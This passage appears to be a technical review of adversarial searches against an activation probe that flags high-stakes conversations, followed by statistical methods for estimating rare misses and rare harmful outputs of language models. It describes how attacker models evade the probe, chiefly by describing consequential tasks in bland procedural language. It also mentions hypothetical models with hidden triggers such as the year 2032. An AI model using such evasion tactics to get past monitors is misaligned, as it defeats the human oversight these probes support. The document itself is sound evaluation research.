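where v is a learned vector and the weights aⱼ, which add up to 1, depend on a second learned vector. A token can therefore look alarming and still count for little. Suppose one word has a value of 6 but a weight of only 0.05, and the rest of the text has a value of −1. The sum is −0.65 and the score is 0.34, which is below a threshold of 0.5. The researchers show a miss of this kind, in which the word "jammer" had a high value but most of the weight went to words such as "research" and "purposes".

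GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated the training data. It described high-stakes and low-stakes situations of about equal length in the same domain, then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send. When the researchers had simply asked for examples, the results relied too much on particular words, so they varied the tone, length, style and language, and removed texts dominated by telltale words. They also had GPT-4o rate the stakes from 1 to 10 and discarded texts rated 4 to 7. A classifier that only counts words still labels 88.9% of the training data correctly, using words like "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "delightful" for low stakes.

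On six other datasets, including medical reports and social media posts, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.916, so it scored a random high-stakes text above a random low-stakes one about 92% of the time. Medium-sized language models perform similarly but use roughly a million times as much compute. However, when the threshold was set for a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes texts.

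A probe can also have a high AUROC despite a serious blind spot. If it ranks 5% of high-stakes texts below every low-stakes text and ranks the rest correctly, its AUROC is 0.95. These datasets also contain few borderline cases, because the researchers removed texts with middling ratings from them too.

McKenzie and colleagues already knew of some weaknesses from about 100 prompts they had written by hand. Humour, ethical-sounding language, or an innocuous request placed next to a dangerous one could lower the score of a high-stakes text. The probe also wrongly flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

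### How the search works

Phil Blandfort had helped build the original probe. He and Robert Graham trained their own version, with an AUROC of 0.91, and tested it as follows:

1. An attacker model writes five conversations that it expects to be high-stakes but to get a low score.
2. The probe scores them. Anything below 0.5 counts as low-stakes.
3. A judge model, the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5, decides whether a person would clearly see each conversation as high-stakes.
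4. The attacker learns which conversations succeeded, with brief reasons, and writes five more.

A run has 20 rounds, and the attacker always sees the full history. The attacker starts without examples and never has access to the probe's weights or the model's activations. At the end, it summarizes what worked and what didn't.

If s(x) is the probe's score and J(x) is 1 when the judge considers a conversation x high-stakes, the search looks for

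J(x) = 1 and s(x) < 0.5.

Maximising s(x) can't produce such a conversation, and minimising it without the judge would produce small talk. Blandfort and Graham also searched for false alarms by reversing both conditions, looking for conversations that the probe scores high but the judge considers low-stakes. This resembles activation maximisation with a judge added.

This setup partly answers Shlegeris's worry that a search guided by a model's own notion of violence would find only what the classifier already detects, because the attacker's concept of high stakes doesn't come from the probe. But GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the attackers, so in those runs the attacker and the judge probably had similar concepts of high stakes. Such a search may never produce a kind of high-stakes situation that GPT-5 doesn't recognise, and the judge would reject it if it did. The similarity may also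 have made it easier for GPT-5 than for other attackers to produce examples that the judge accepted.

### How many candidates fooled the probe

The table shows the share of each attacker's conversations that were misses or false alarms, according to the judge. The other three attackers were open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

| Attacker | Misses: first batch | Second half | All rounds | False alarms: first batch | Second half | All rounds |
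| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 63.6% | 48.9% | 20.0% | 88.0% | 75.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0% | 7.3% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0% | 42.0% | 36.6% | 4.0% | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 22.5% | 20.4% | 0% | 21.6% | 17.5% |

The first-batch figures seem to come from five runs with five conversations each, so GPT-5's 8.0% would be two misses out of 25. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 26%, and even the top of that range is far below 63.6%, so feedback clearly helped GPT-5. It didn't help GPT-OSS-120B find misses. About a third of that model's replies were unusable, mostly because they weren't in the requested format, and the percentages exclude them.

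Blandfort and Graham label these numbers "FNR" and "FPR", the usual abbreviations for false-negative and false-positive rates, but they measure something different. A false-negative rate divides misses by the number of high-stakes texts. Here the denominator includes every candidate, even those that the judge considered low-stakes:

share of misses = share judged high-stakes × probe's miss rate on those.

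A result of 64% could mean that 80% of the candidates were high-stakes and the probe missed 80% of them, or that 64% were high-stakes and it missed them all. Either way, 64% is not an estimate of how often the probe misses high-stakes conversations in ordinary use, because GPT-5 wrote these conversations to fool the probe and had seen at least 50 results by the second half.

Another reason for caution is that the 0.5 threshold for flagging may be too strict. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe's scores were consistently lower than GPT-4o's ratings would imply. Some of the misses may score 0.4, and the probe would catch those at a slightly lower threshold. Blandfort and Graham published every conversation with its score, so an evaluator could count how many misses remain at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.1 without running a new search.

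### Results in particular scenarios

Blandfort and Graham also asked for misses set in one of five scenarios, and had the judge check that each conversation fitted its scenario. To save money, they used a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. When GPT-5 could write about anything, 85% of its candidates in the search for misses were misses of this probe, and 68% of those in the search for false alarms were false alarms.

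| Scenario | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A misaligned AI agent talking to an employee | 89% | 3% |
| Financial decisions | 87% | 33% |
| Mental health | 85% | 19% |
| Medical chatbot | 46% | 34% |
| Illegal or unethical plans | 40% | 51% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and Blandfort and Graham warn that repeated runs can differ substantially. Another table in their paper gives 80% instead of 46% for medical misses, without explaining the difference. The higher figure raises the average for misses from 69% to 76%. These results are too unreliable to conclude that the probe handles medical conversations better than financial ones.

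The 3% for misaligned agents may also have little to do with the probe. A conversation could count as a false alarm only if it involved a misaligned AI agent and the judge still considered it low-stakes, and there may not be many such conversations.

The single runs make comparisons between attackers unreliable too. For Gemma, the average share of misses rose from 33% without a scenario to 44% with one. Blandfort and Graham suggest that a scenario may help smaller models by narrowing the choices. But Gemma's medical run had 89% misses. If it had produced none, Gemma's average with a scenario would have been 27%, and the scenarios would seem to have made the task harder.

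### Important tasks in bland language

The main blind spot GPT-5 found was administrative tasks that have important consequences but are described in bland, procedural language. In one example, a user asks for a neutral two-sentence note telling hospital staff to stop programming patients' pain-relief pumps because the orders don't match the devices. A mistake could give a patient the wrong dose, but nothing in the wording sounds urgent.

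In its summary of one run, GPT-5 listed what failed as well as what worked. The successful conversations were about topics such as university registration, payroll and paperwork for new employees. Conversations about surgery, eviction or insider trading usually failed, as did those that focused on severe consequences. The failures are useful because they suggest where the blind spot ends.

The false alarms fit the same explanation. The Llama probe flagged an economics class exercise about a financial crisis, and the Qwen3-8B probe flagged a question about a $0.99 set of digital brushes whose licence mentioned statutory damages. Both probes seem to have partly learned how alarming a text sounds, which usually correlates with how much is at stake. Their training data would encourage this, because word counts predict its labels well. But the Llama probe can't be relying only on word counts,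 because it did much better on the unfamiliar datasets than a classifier that does. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a newer probe on examples from the same data, so that probe could share any blind spot the data caused.

No one has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to write four versions of the hospital note, combining a serious or trivial problem with a calm or alarmed tone. If, over many such sets, changing the tone shifts the score more than changing the problem does, the explanation is probably right. The token values would also help test it. In the "jammer" example, the probe gave the important word a high value but too little weight. If every token in the hospital note has a low value, changing the weights won't fix the miss.

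Other finds are less convincing. Llama 3.3 70B found that vague language can hide high stakes, but the published example only mentions trouble sleeping and something unspecified on the user's mind. In another of its examples, which scored just 0.05, the user wants a new hobby, and the assistant replies, "Something to help me cope with the stress of a recent diagnosis". The attacker seems to have written part of the user's message as the assistant's reply. It is debatable whether either conversation is high-stakes.

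### When the judge is wrong

Blandfort and Graham read some of the judge's decisions and mostly agreed with them. In one exception, a user had trouble updating the mailing address of an investment account, and the judge called this high-stakes because it involved access to a financial account. This disagreement matters because the main finding also concerns administrative requests.

A search can make a judge's errors much more common than they would be in a random sample. Suppose the attacker can write two kinds of conversation:

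| | Judge says high-stakes | Probe scores it low | Counted as a miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious but calmly worded | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| Trivial paperwork | 60% | 95% | 57% |

The numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that the judge and the probe err independently. An attacker rewarded for successes does best by always writing about trivial paperwork, and every miss it reports will then be false, because the probe is right about those texts. Redwood's writers had a similar incentive to submit borderline injuries.

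The judge also applied a different standard than the one used to train the probe. McKenzie and colleagues counted a text as high-stakes only if GPT-4o rated it at least 8 out of 10, while Blandfort and Graham asked GPT-5 for a yes or no. A request to fix a payroll error might get a 5 from GPT-4o and a yes from GPT-5, and the probe would never have seen a training example like it. An evaluator could check for this by having GPT-4o rate the reported misses with the original instructions and counting only those rated at least 8.

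Blandfort and Graham similarly suggest having the judge give a score from 1 to 100 and setting a strict cut-off. However, *CART* (2026), a method for testing language models with a similar feedback loop, reports high agreement on yes-or-no verdicts but less stable risk scores, and warns against treating any single model judge as an oracle. Describing the concept to the judge in more detail, which Blandfort and Graham also suggest, may therefore be safer than relying on a finer scale.

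Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. When McKenzie and colleagues labelled 20 texts from each dataset themselves, two people agreed on whether a text was high or low stakes 78% of the time, and a person agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time. On prompts written to provoke harmful answers, many of which depended on cultural knowledge, two people agreed only 58% of the time. Ambiguous texts had already been removed, so agreement on the attackers' conversations would probably be lower.

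Having people label a random sample of the reported misses would still be worthwhile. If they rejected 30 out of 100, the share of false reports would probably be between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to tell whether the main finding mostly reflects the probe's errors or the judge's.

### Many misses of one kind

If all five of GPT-5's runs had 20 rounds, they produced about 240 misses of the Llama probe. These may reflect far fewer weaknesses, possibly fewer than 20. GPT-5 was told to write diverse conversations and that duplicates would count only once, but an attacker can avoid a duplicate by changing the university, the office and the missing document.

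Blandfort and Graham found that attackers tended to settle on a strategy within the first three rounds. The choice of strategy greatly affected how many misses they found. In one run, 78% of Gemma's candidates were misses of the Llama probe, while two other runs produced none. If the 20.4% average covers five equally long runs including that one, that run produced about three quarters of Gemma's misses.

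This is why the researchers recommend several runs instead of one long one. Suppose a run has a one-in-three chance of starting with a strategy that works. An evaluator who does one run has a 67% chance of finding nothing and might conclude that the probe is robust. With five runs, the chance of finding nothing falls to 13%. Later runs could also exclude the kinds of miss that earlier runs found, though Blandfort and Graham didn't do this.

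The share of successful candidates is therefore a poor measure of what a search has discovered. A better one would group the misses by kind and compute

1 / Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of misses that belong to kind k. Sixty misses about paperwork give a value of 1. Twenty misses divided equally among four kinds give a value of 4, although the search found only a third as many. Like Bansal and Weld's coverage measure, this gives little credit for finding the same weakness again.

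Later work on language models' own failures has moved in this direction. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups individual failures into modes. It compares its method with earlier ones and notes that a high rate of successful attacks doesn't necessarily mean better discovery of failures. A March 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a search for categories of user queries that reliably make a model act out of character. For a probe, this would mean proposing a description such as "calm messages about faulty medical equipment", writing many conversations that fit it, and measuring how many the probe misses. The resulting miss rate for that kind of text would be much closer to evidence of a blind spot than a list of successful attacks is.

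### Retraining a probe on what the search finds

Blandfort and Graham hoped to alternate between searching for misses and retraining the probe on them, but left this for future work. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, tried it on Gemma 3 27B with probes for high-stakes conversations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Each probe began with 50 conversations written by a language model and went through ten rounds of search and retraining. Two variants of the procedure gave different results, so most cells below have two numbers. All are AUROCs on separate datasets, averaged over four attackers except in the last column.

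| Probe | Before | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Best result without a search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes | 0.850 | 0.887, 0.897 | 0.859, 0.902 | 0.949 |
| Harmful replies | 0.876 | 0.841, 0.840 | 0.888, 0.878 | 0.911 |
| Following instructions | 0.742 | 0.782, 0.801 | 0.785, 0.867 | 0.932 |

Most of the high-stakes probe's improvement came in the first round. In one variant, the probe then lost most of that gain. Repetitive misses or wrong labels from the judge could explain this, but the results don't show which.

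For the last column, a language model wrote training examples from a prompt that described the kinds of conversation in the test datasets. For the high-stakes probe, 80 such examples gave an AUROC of 0.911 to 0.925, better than ten rounds of search. But a developer often can't describe future conversations that well. When the prompt only defined the concept, 590 examples gave an AUROC of 0.842 to 0.900, depending on which model wrote them. The better variant of the search did about as well as the best of these.

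Checkervarty's other experiments may help explain why the search added so little for high stakes. A probe trained on only one kind of high-stakes conversation, such as medical dialogues, had a median AUROC of 0.98 on generated conversations of the other kinds. The median was 0.80 for probes that detect following instructions. If training on one kind of example already helps the probe detect the others, new examples are less valuable. But this result covers only the four kinds that Checkervarty tested, which didn't include bland administrative tasks.

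For the same reason, these AUROCs can't show whether retraining fixed the misses the search had found. A probe could learn to recognise every calm hospital note and barely improve on datasets that contain few of them. Testing the fix would require new examples of each kind of miss, similar harmless texts, and a fresh search against the retrained probe. It's also important to hold out some ordinary data, to check that retraining hasn't made the probe worse on other texts. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) retrains a prompt-injection classifier on hard examples after the fifth and tenth rounds, and tests each version on data the search never used.

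A language model can enlarge the training set by writing more examples of each miss, but these examples may be too similar to one another. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) used a model to generate more spam from a few examples, and human reviewers found some of the results highly similar. Using real conversations avoids this problem. McKenzie and colleagues found that further training on just 32 labelled examples from the same source as a test dataset improved their probe's performance on that dataset. They chose the examples at random, so this method can adapt a probe to ordinary traffic but may do little for a rare blind spot.

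Changing which activations a probe uses can work better than more training. In *Latent Undertow*, typing errors near the end of a message reduced a probe's recall by 12.0 percentage points at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. Training on messages with such errors reduced the drop to 3.7 points. Adding a short fixed text after the message and having the probe use the activations there reduced it to 0.6 points. The effect of the typos has mostly faded by that point. The added text probably wouldn't help with the hospital note, which is calm throughout.

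## Estimating how often undiscovered misses occur

Misses from an adversarial search, such as GPT-5's, don't show how often a detector misses in ordinary use, and neither does the effort it took to find them. Ziegler and colleagues write that very low failure rates are hard to measure, so they propose measuring the miss rate on adversarial datasets and the difficulty of finding a new miss instead. Both are useful for comparing classifiers, but finding a miss depends on what the writers searching for it think of, not on how often it occurs in use. Suppose an injury classifier accepts every text about harpoons. Writers who think of harpoons will find a miss within minutes even if harpoons appear in one story in a billion, while writers who don't could find nothing in a month even if most users write about whaling.

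### What two misses show about the rate

Estimating a miss rate requires a sample of ordinary text. In Redwood's sample, people judged 2,447 snippets injurious, and the final classifier missed 2 of them (0.08%).

When misses are this rare, their number in a sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If a sample should contain λ misses on average, the chance of exactly k is e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!. The ends of the 95% interval are the values of λ at which two misses would only just be plausible:

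- At the upper end, the chance of two or fewer is 2.5%. Solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025 gives λ ≈ 7.22.
- At the lower end, the chance of two or more is 2.5%. Solving 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ ≈ 0.24.

Dividing by 2,447 gives an interval of roughly 0.01% to 0.3%, so the classifier might miss anywhere from one injurious text in 10,000 to one in 340. To expect ten misses, Redwood would have needed about 500,000 labelled snippets instead of 100,033, and the interval would still have run from about half the estimate to almost double it.

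The interval also depends on the labels being correct. The researchers thought neither of the final classifier's two misses was clearly injurious, so someone with a stricter standard for injury might have counted no misses.

### When a sample contains no misses

Zero misses don't imply a miss rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n harmful texts contain no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this satisfies

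(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no misses in 2,447 texts, the rate could still be 0.12%. (This bound limits the rate only from above. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n.)

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training) that fails thousands of times in an evaluation and then works after a million attempts in deployment. If it works once in a million attempts on average, there is a 99.7% chance that 3,000 attempts will all fail. By the rule of three, those failures rule out only success rates above 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

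### Sampling more where misses are likely

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 unflagged texts and an evaluator can label 1,000 of them. A search has picked out a suspect slice of 10,000 texts, for example by grouping the detector's confident predictions. The evaluator labels 500 random texts from the slice and 500 from the rest.

| | Suspect slice | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts | 10,000 | 990,000 |
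| Labelled | 500 | 500 |
| Misses found | 25 | 0 |
| Estimated misses in total | 500 | 0 |
| 95% range | about 330 to 730 | up to about 5,900 |

The last figure comes from the rule of three, which gives 3/500 of 990,000, or about 5,900. All the misses the evaluator has seen are in the slice, but there could be almost 12 times as many outside it. By labeling more of the slice, the evaluator would find more misses but wouldn't lower that bound. To lower it to 500, the evaluator would need about 5,900 labels from outside the slice, with no misses among them.

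This is a simple case of importance sampling, which Oikarinen and colleagues used to choose images for their raters. Let p(x) be the chance of drawing text x in ordinary random sampling and q(x) its chance under the distribution the evaluator uses instead, which should be richer in misses. If m(x) is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of misses is

(1/n) Σᵢ m(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where the n texts xᵢ come from q. A text that q makes 50 times as likely counts for a fiftieth as much, so on average the estimate is right, provided that q gives every possible miss some chance.

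In the example, p(x) is 1 in 1,000,000 for every text. Half the draws go to the slice, so a text there has a q(x) of 1 in 20,000 and a weight of 0.02. A text outside has a weight of 1.98. The weights of the 25 misses add up to 0.5, and dividing by the 1,000 draws gives 0.05%, or 500 texts in a million. A single miss from outside the slice would have added 1,980 texts to that estimate. A judge's mistake there would change the estimate by the same amount, so several people should check any such miss before it is included.

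The evaluator also has to know p and q. That is easy when drawing from a fixed pool, because the evaluator chooses q. But nobody knows how likely Redwood's writers were to think of a particular snippet (q) or how often users would write it (p), so the misses the writers found can't be weighted.

### When the search avoids a blind spot

Now suppose the pool contains 1,000 missed texts about accidents, and the evaluator draws texts using a suspicion score that rates them all very low. Each draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking one of them, compared with 1 in 1,000 under random sampling, so each one drawn gets a weight of 100. In 99% of runs, 1,000 draws include none of these texts, and the estimate leaves them out. In the other 1%, drawing just one of them adds 100,000 misses to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but the evaluator does only one run.

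Nothing in a typical run reveals the problem, because the evaluator never drew the texts with large weights. A good precaution is to choose half the texts by the score and half at random. No weight can then exceed 2, and 1,000 draws have about a 39% chance of including at least one of the accidents.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of an importance sampling estimate into two parts. Relative to the square of the true rate, it is

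(1/n) · [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ],

where r is the share of draws that are misses, and D measures how unevenly q covers them. (D is the average of (p′/q′ − 1)² over the misses that q draws, where p′ and q′ are a miss's shares of all misses under p and q.) Their paper is about a language model's outputs, but the formula holds for any rare event.

Studies of adversarial search usually report something like r, the share of the search's draws that are misses. But a search with a high r can still give a worse estimate of the miss rate than random sampling. Suppose one text in 10,000 is a miss, and half of all misses are of one kind, but only 1 in 100,000 of the misses the search draws are of that kind. Even if 90% of the search's draws are misses, the estimate's relative variance per draw is about 27,800, compared with 9,999 for random sampling.

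### Estimating a language model's rare outputs

Most research on estimating very rare failures concerns what a language model outputs rather than what a detector misses. Wu and Hilton (2024) defined one version of the problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment. Their paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, calls it low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model ranks a particular token as the most likely next one on random inputs from a given distribution, even when this is too rare to observe by sampling.

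They used models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or independently drawn English words. The target tokens had true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they measured using 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. One changes the probability of each input token separately, according to how much it tends to raise the target token's score. The other uses

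q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x) / T),

where M(x) is the target token's score on the whole input x and T controls how strongly high scores count. It moves through possible inputs by swapping tokens, much as GCG does. This is a restrained form of activation maximisation, because the factor p(x) keeps the search near inputs that actually occur.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an input that produces the target. The more sophisticated of ARC's two versions, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. Suppose each part contributes a number, and the model outputs the target token when the two numbers add up to more than 10. Among 1,000 inputs, the highest first number is 6 and the highest second number is 5, but they come from different inputs, and no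 input's sum reaches 10. If only the 6 and the 5 exceed 10 together, out of 1,000,000 possible combinations, the estimate is 1 in a million. But QLD treats the two parts as independent, and if they are never high together, the true probability is zero.

In ARC's comparison, both importance sampling methods beat QLD. The other extrapolation method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, did barely better than always guessing the same number.

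ARC remained more interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a positive case. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* illustrates this with a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit number. Finding an input that gives a particular number is computationally infeasible, but estimating the probability of that number is easy because the outputs behave as if random. In a talk on this work, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A detector could have misses that are similarly hard to trigger.

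The task also covers a detector's misses if the rare event is defined as a judge finding the concept when the detector doesn't. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model's verdict could define an event such as writing buggy code, and a judge model's verdict could define a miss in the same way. They didn't test this.

### Objections to extrapolation

A former ARC researcher, in *Low Probability Estimation*, doubts that the approach can work. One objection is that the estimate depends on how properties of real inputs are correlated, and the model's internals may not contain that information because it is a fact about what people write. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together,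 the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher.

According to the post, ARC replies that an estimate only has to be as good as the information that is, in some sense, available to the model. That may be enough to catch a model that plans to misbehave, since the plan depends on its own expectations. But an evaluator who wants to know how many harmful texts a detector misses per month needs the real frequency, so the objection seems right for this purpose.

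The post also describes a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large to factor at present. Any test distribution that people can construct will give the correct factors an astronomically low probability. Even a perfect estimate of how often the model misbehaves would then be astronomically low, and training the model to reduce that estimate would achieve nothing.

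The last objection is that ARC's experiment was a "negative result", since extrapolation lost to importance sampling. Later work weakens this one. ARC scored an estimate by

true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1,

which gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have these probabilities in practice. They reran the methods on the same benchmark without the adjustment. Importance sampling often found no positive case for the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD tended to overestimate but was the strongest of ARC's methods.

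Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method, multilevel splitting in activation space. It breaks a rare event into steps, so six steps with a 10% chance each give an estimate of 1 in a million. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, it beat QLD on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it errs on the high side. An evaluator worried about undiscovered misses might therefore prefer QLD, but couldn't use a method that always overestimates to show that a detector is safe.

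These models are still tiny, and the inputs are still random strings of tokens. The splitting method can also count activations that no real text produces. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain, because a probability of 1 in a billion is estimated from about four observed cases.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a clearer success for reasoning from a network's internals, though only for simple networks with random weights. A method that calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer did best once the probability p fell below 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Always guessing zero came fourth, ahead of ordinary sampling. If the penalty is squared error, guessing zero has an expected penalty of p² and sampling has one of about p/n, so guessing zero is better whenever p is below 1/n.

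### Forecasting from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each query will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording whether it did. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and those probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries increases. In one example, the researchers use an evaluation with 1,000 queries to measure how the probability rises from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%. They then extend this trend to the top 0.001%, the level a deployment with 100,000 queries would reach. They warn that forecasts can depend on which queries are in the evaluation, and that deployment outcomes depend partly on chance.

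An evaluator could try something similar with a detector's scores. If the lowest score among 100 harmful texts is 40%, and among 1,000 it is 10%, a miss may be likely among 10,000 even though none has occurred yet. This might work for scattered errors, where the lowest scores fall gradually until one is a miss. It would probably not work for a blind spot that the sample doesn't contain, because the scores of texts about stabbings are little help in predicting the scores of texts about accidents.

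Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise the 2025 forecasts for using the probability of one fixed harmful answer as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. They estimate the latter with importance sampling. Their proposal distribution q mixes the original model with a version whose activations are shifted by a vector that makes harmful answers more likely. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

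Their results show how much a small sample can miss. When one open model answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A judge that wrongly calls 1 in 10,000 harmless answers harmful would produce a figure of 63% even if every answer were harmless. However, the judge they used found a harmful answer to only 18% of the requests for another model, so judge errors probably don't explain most of the 74%.

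Wording mattered too. For another model, one of 25 ordinary rewordings of a request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the rest, and the forecasts did well. But the set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. If the split ignored which request a rewording came from, nearly every "unseen" query had another version of the same request in the evaluation set. Forecasting for a deployment with new kinds of request would be a harder test.

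Yang and colleagues estimated the probability of even rarer outputs. They trained a copy of the model to produce the rare output more often, guided by a substitute score that doesn't require any examples of the output. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, in the setting that was easiest to verify, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. They also note that the substitute score can safely favour many harmless outputs, which only waste samples, but must cover every important way the event can happen. The same applies to choosing a suspect slice.

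### Applying this to a detector

These output studies keep the query fixed and estimate probabilities over the model's random answers. A detector normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its miss rate depends on which texts it receives. Redwood's classifier received its texts from a story generator, which assigns a probability to every continuation of a given opening, and these probabilities supply p. A version of the generator steered towards injuries would supply q, and the rare event would be a continuation that people judge injurious but the classifier accepts.

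This is close to the commenter's 2021 proposal, with weights added, and Shlegeris's objection still applies. The estimate will usually leave out any kind of miss that the steered generator almost never produces. Taking half the continuations from the unsteered generator would keep every weight below 2, but the evaluator would then use half the labels on ordinary text, where misses are very rare.
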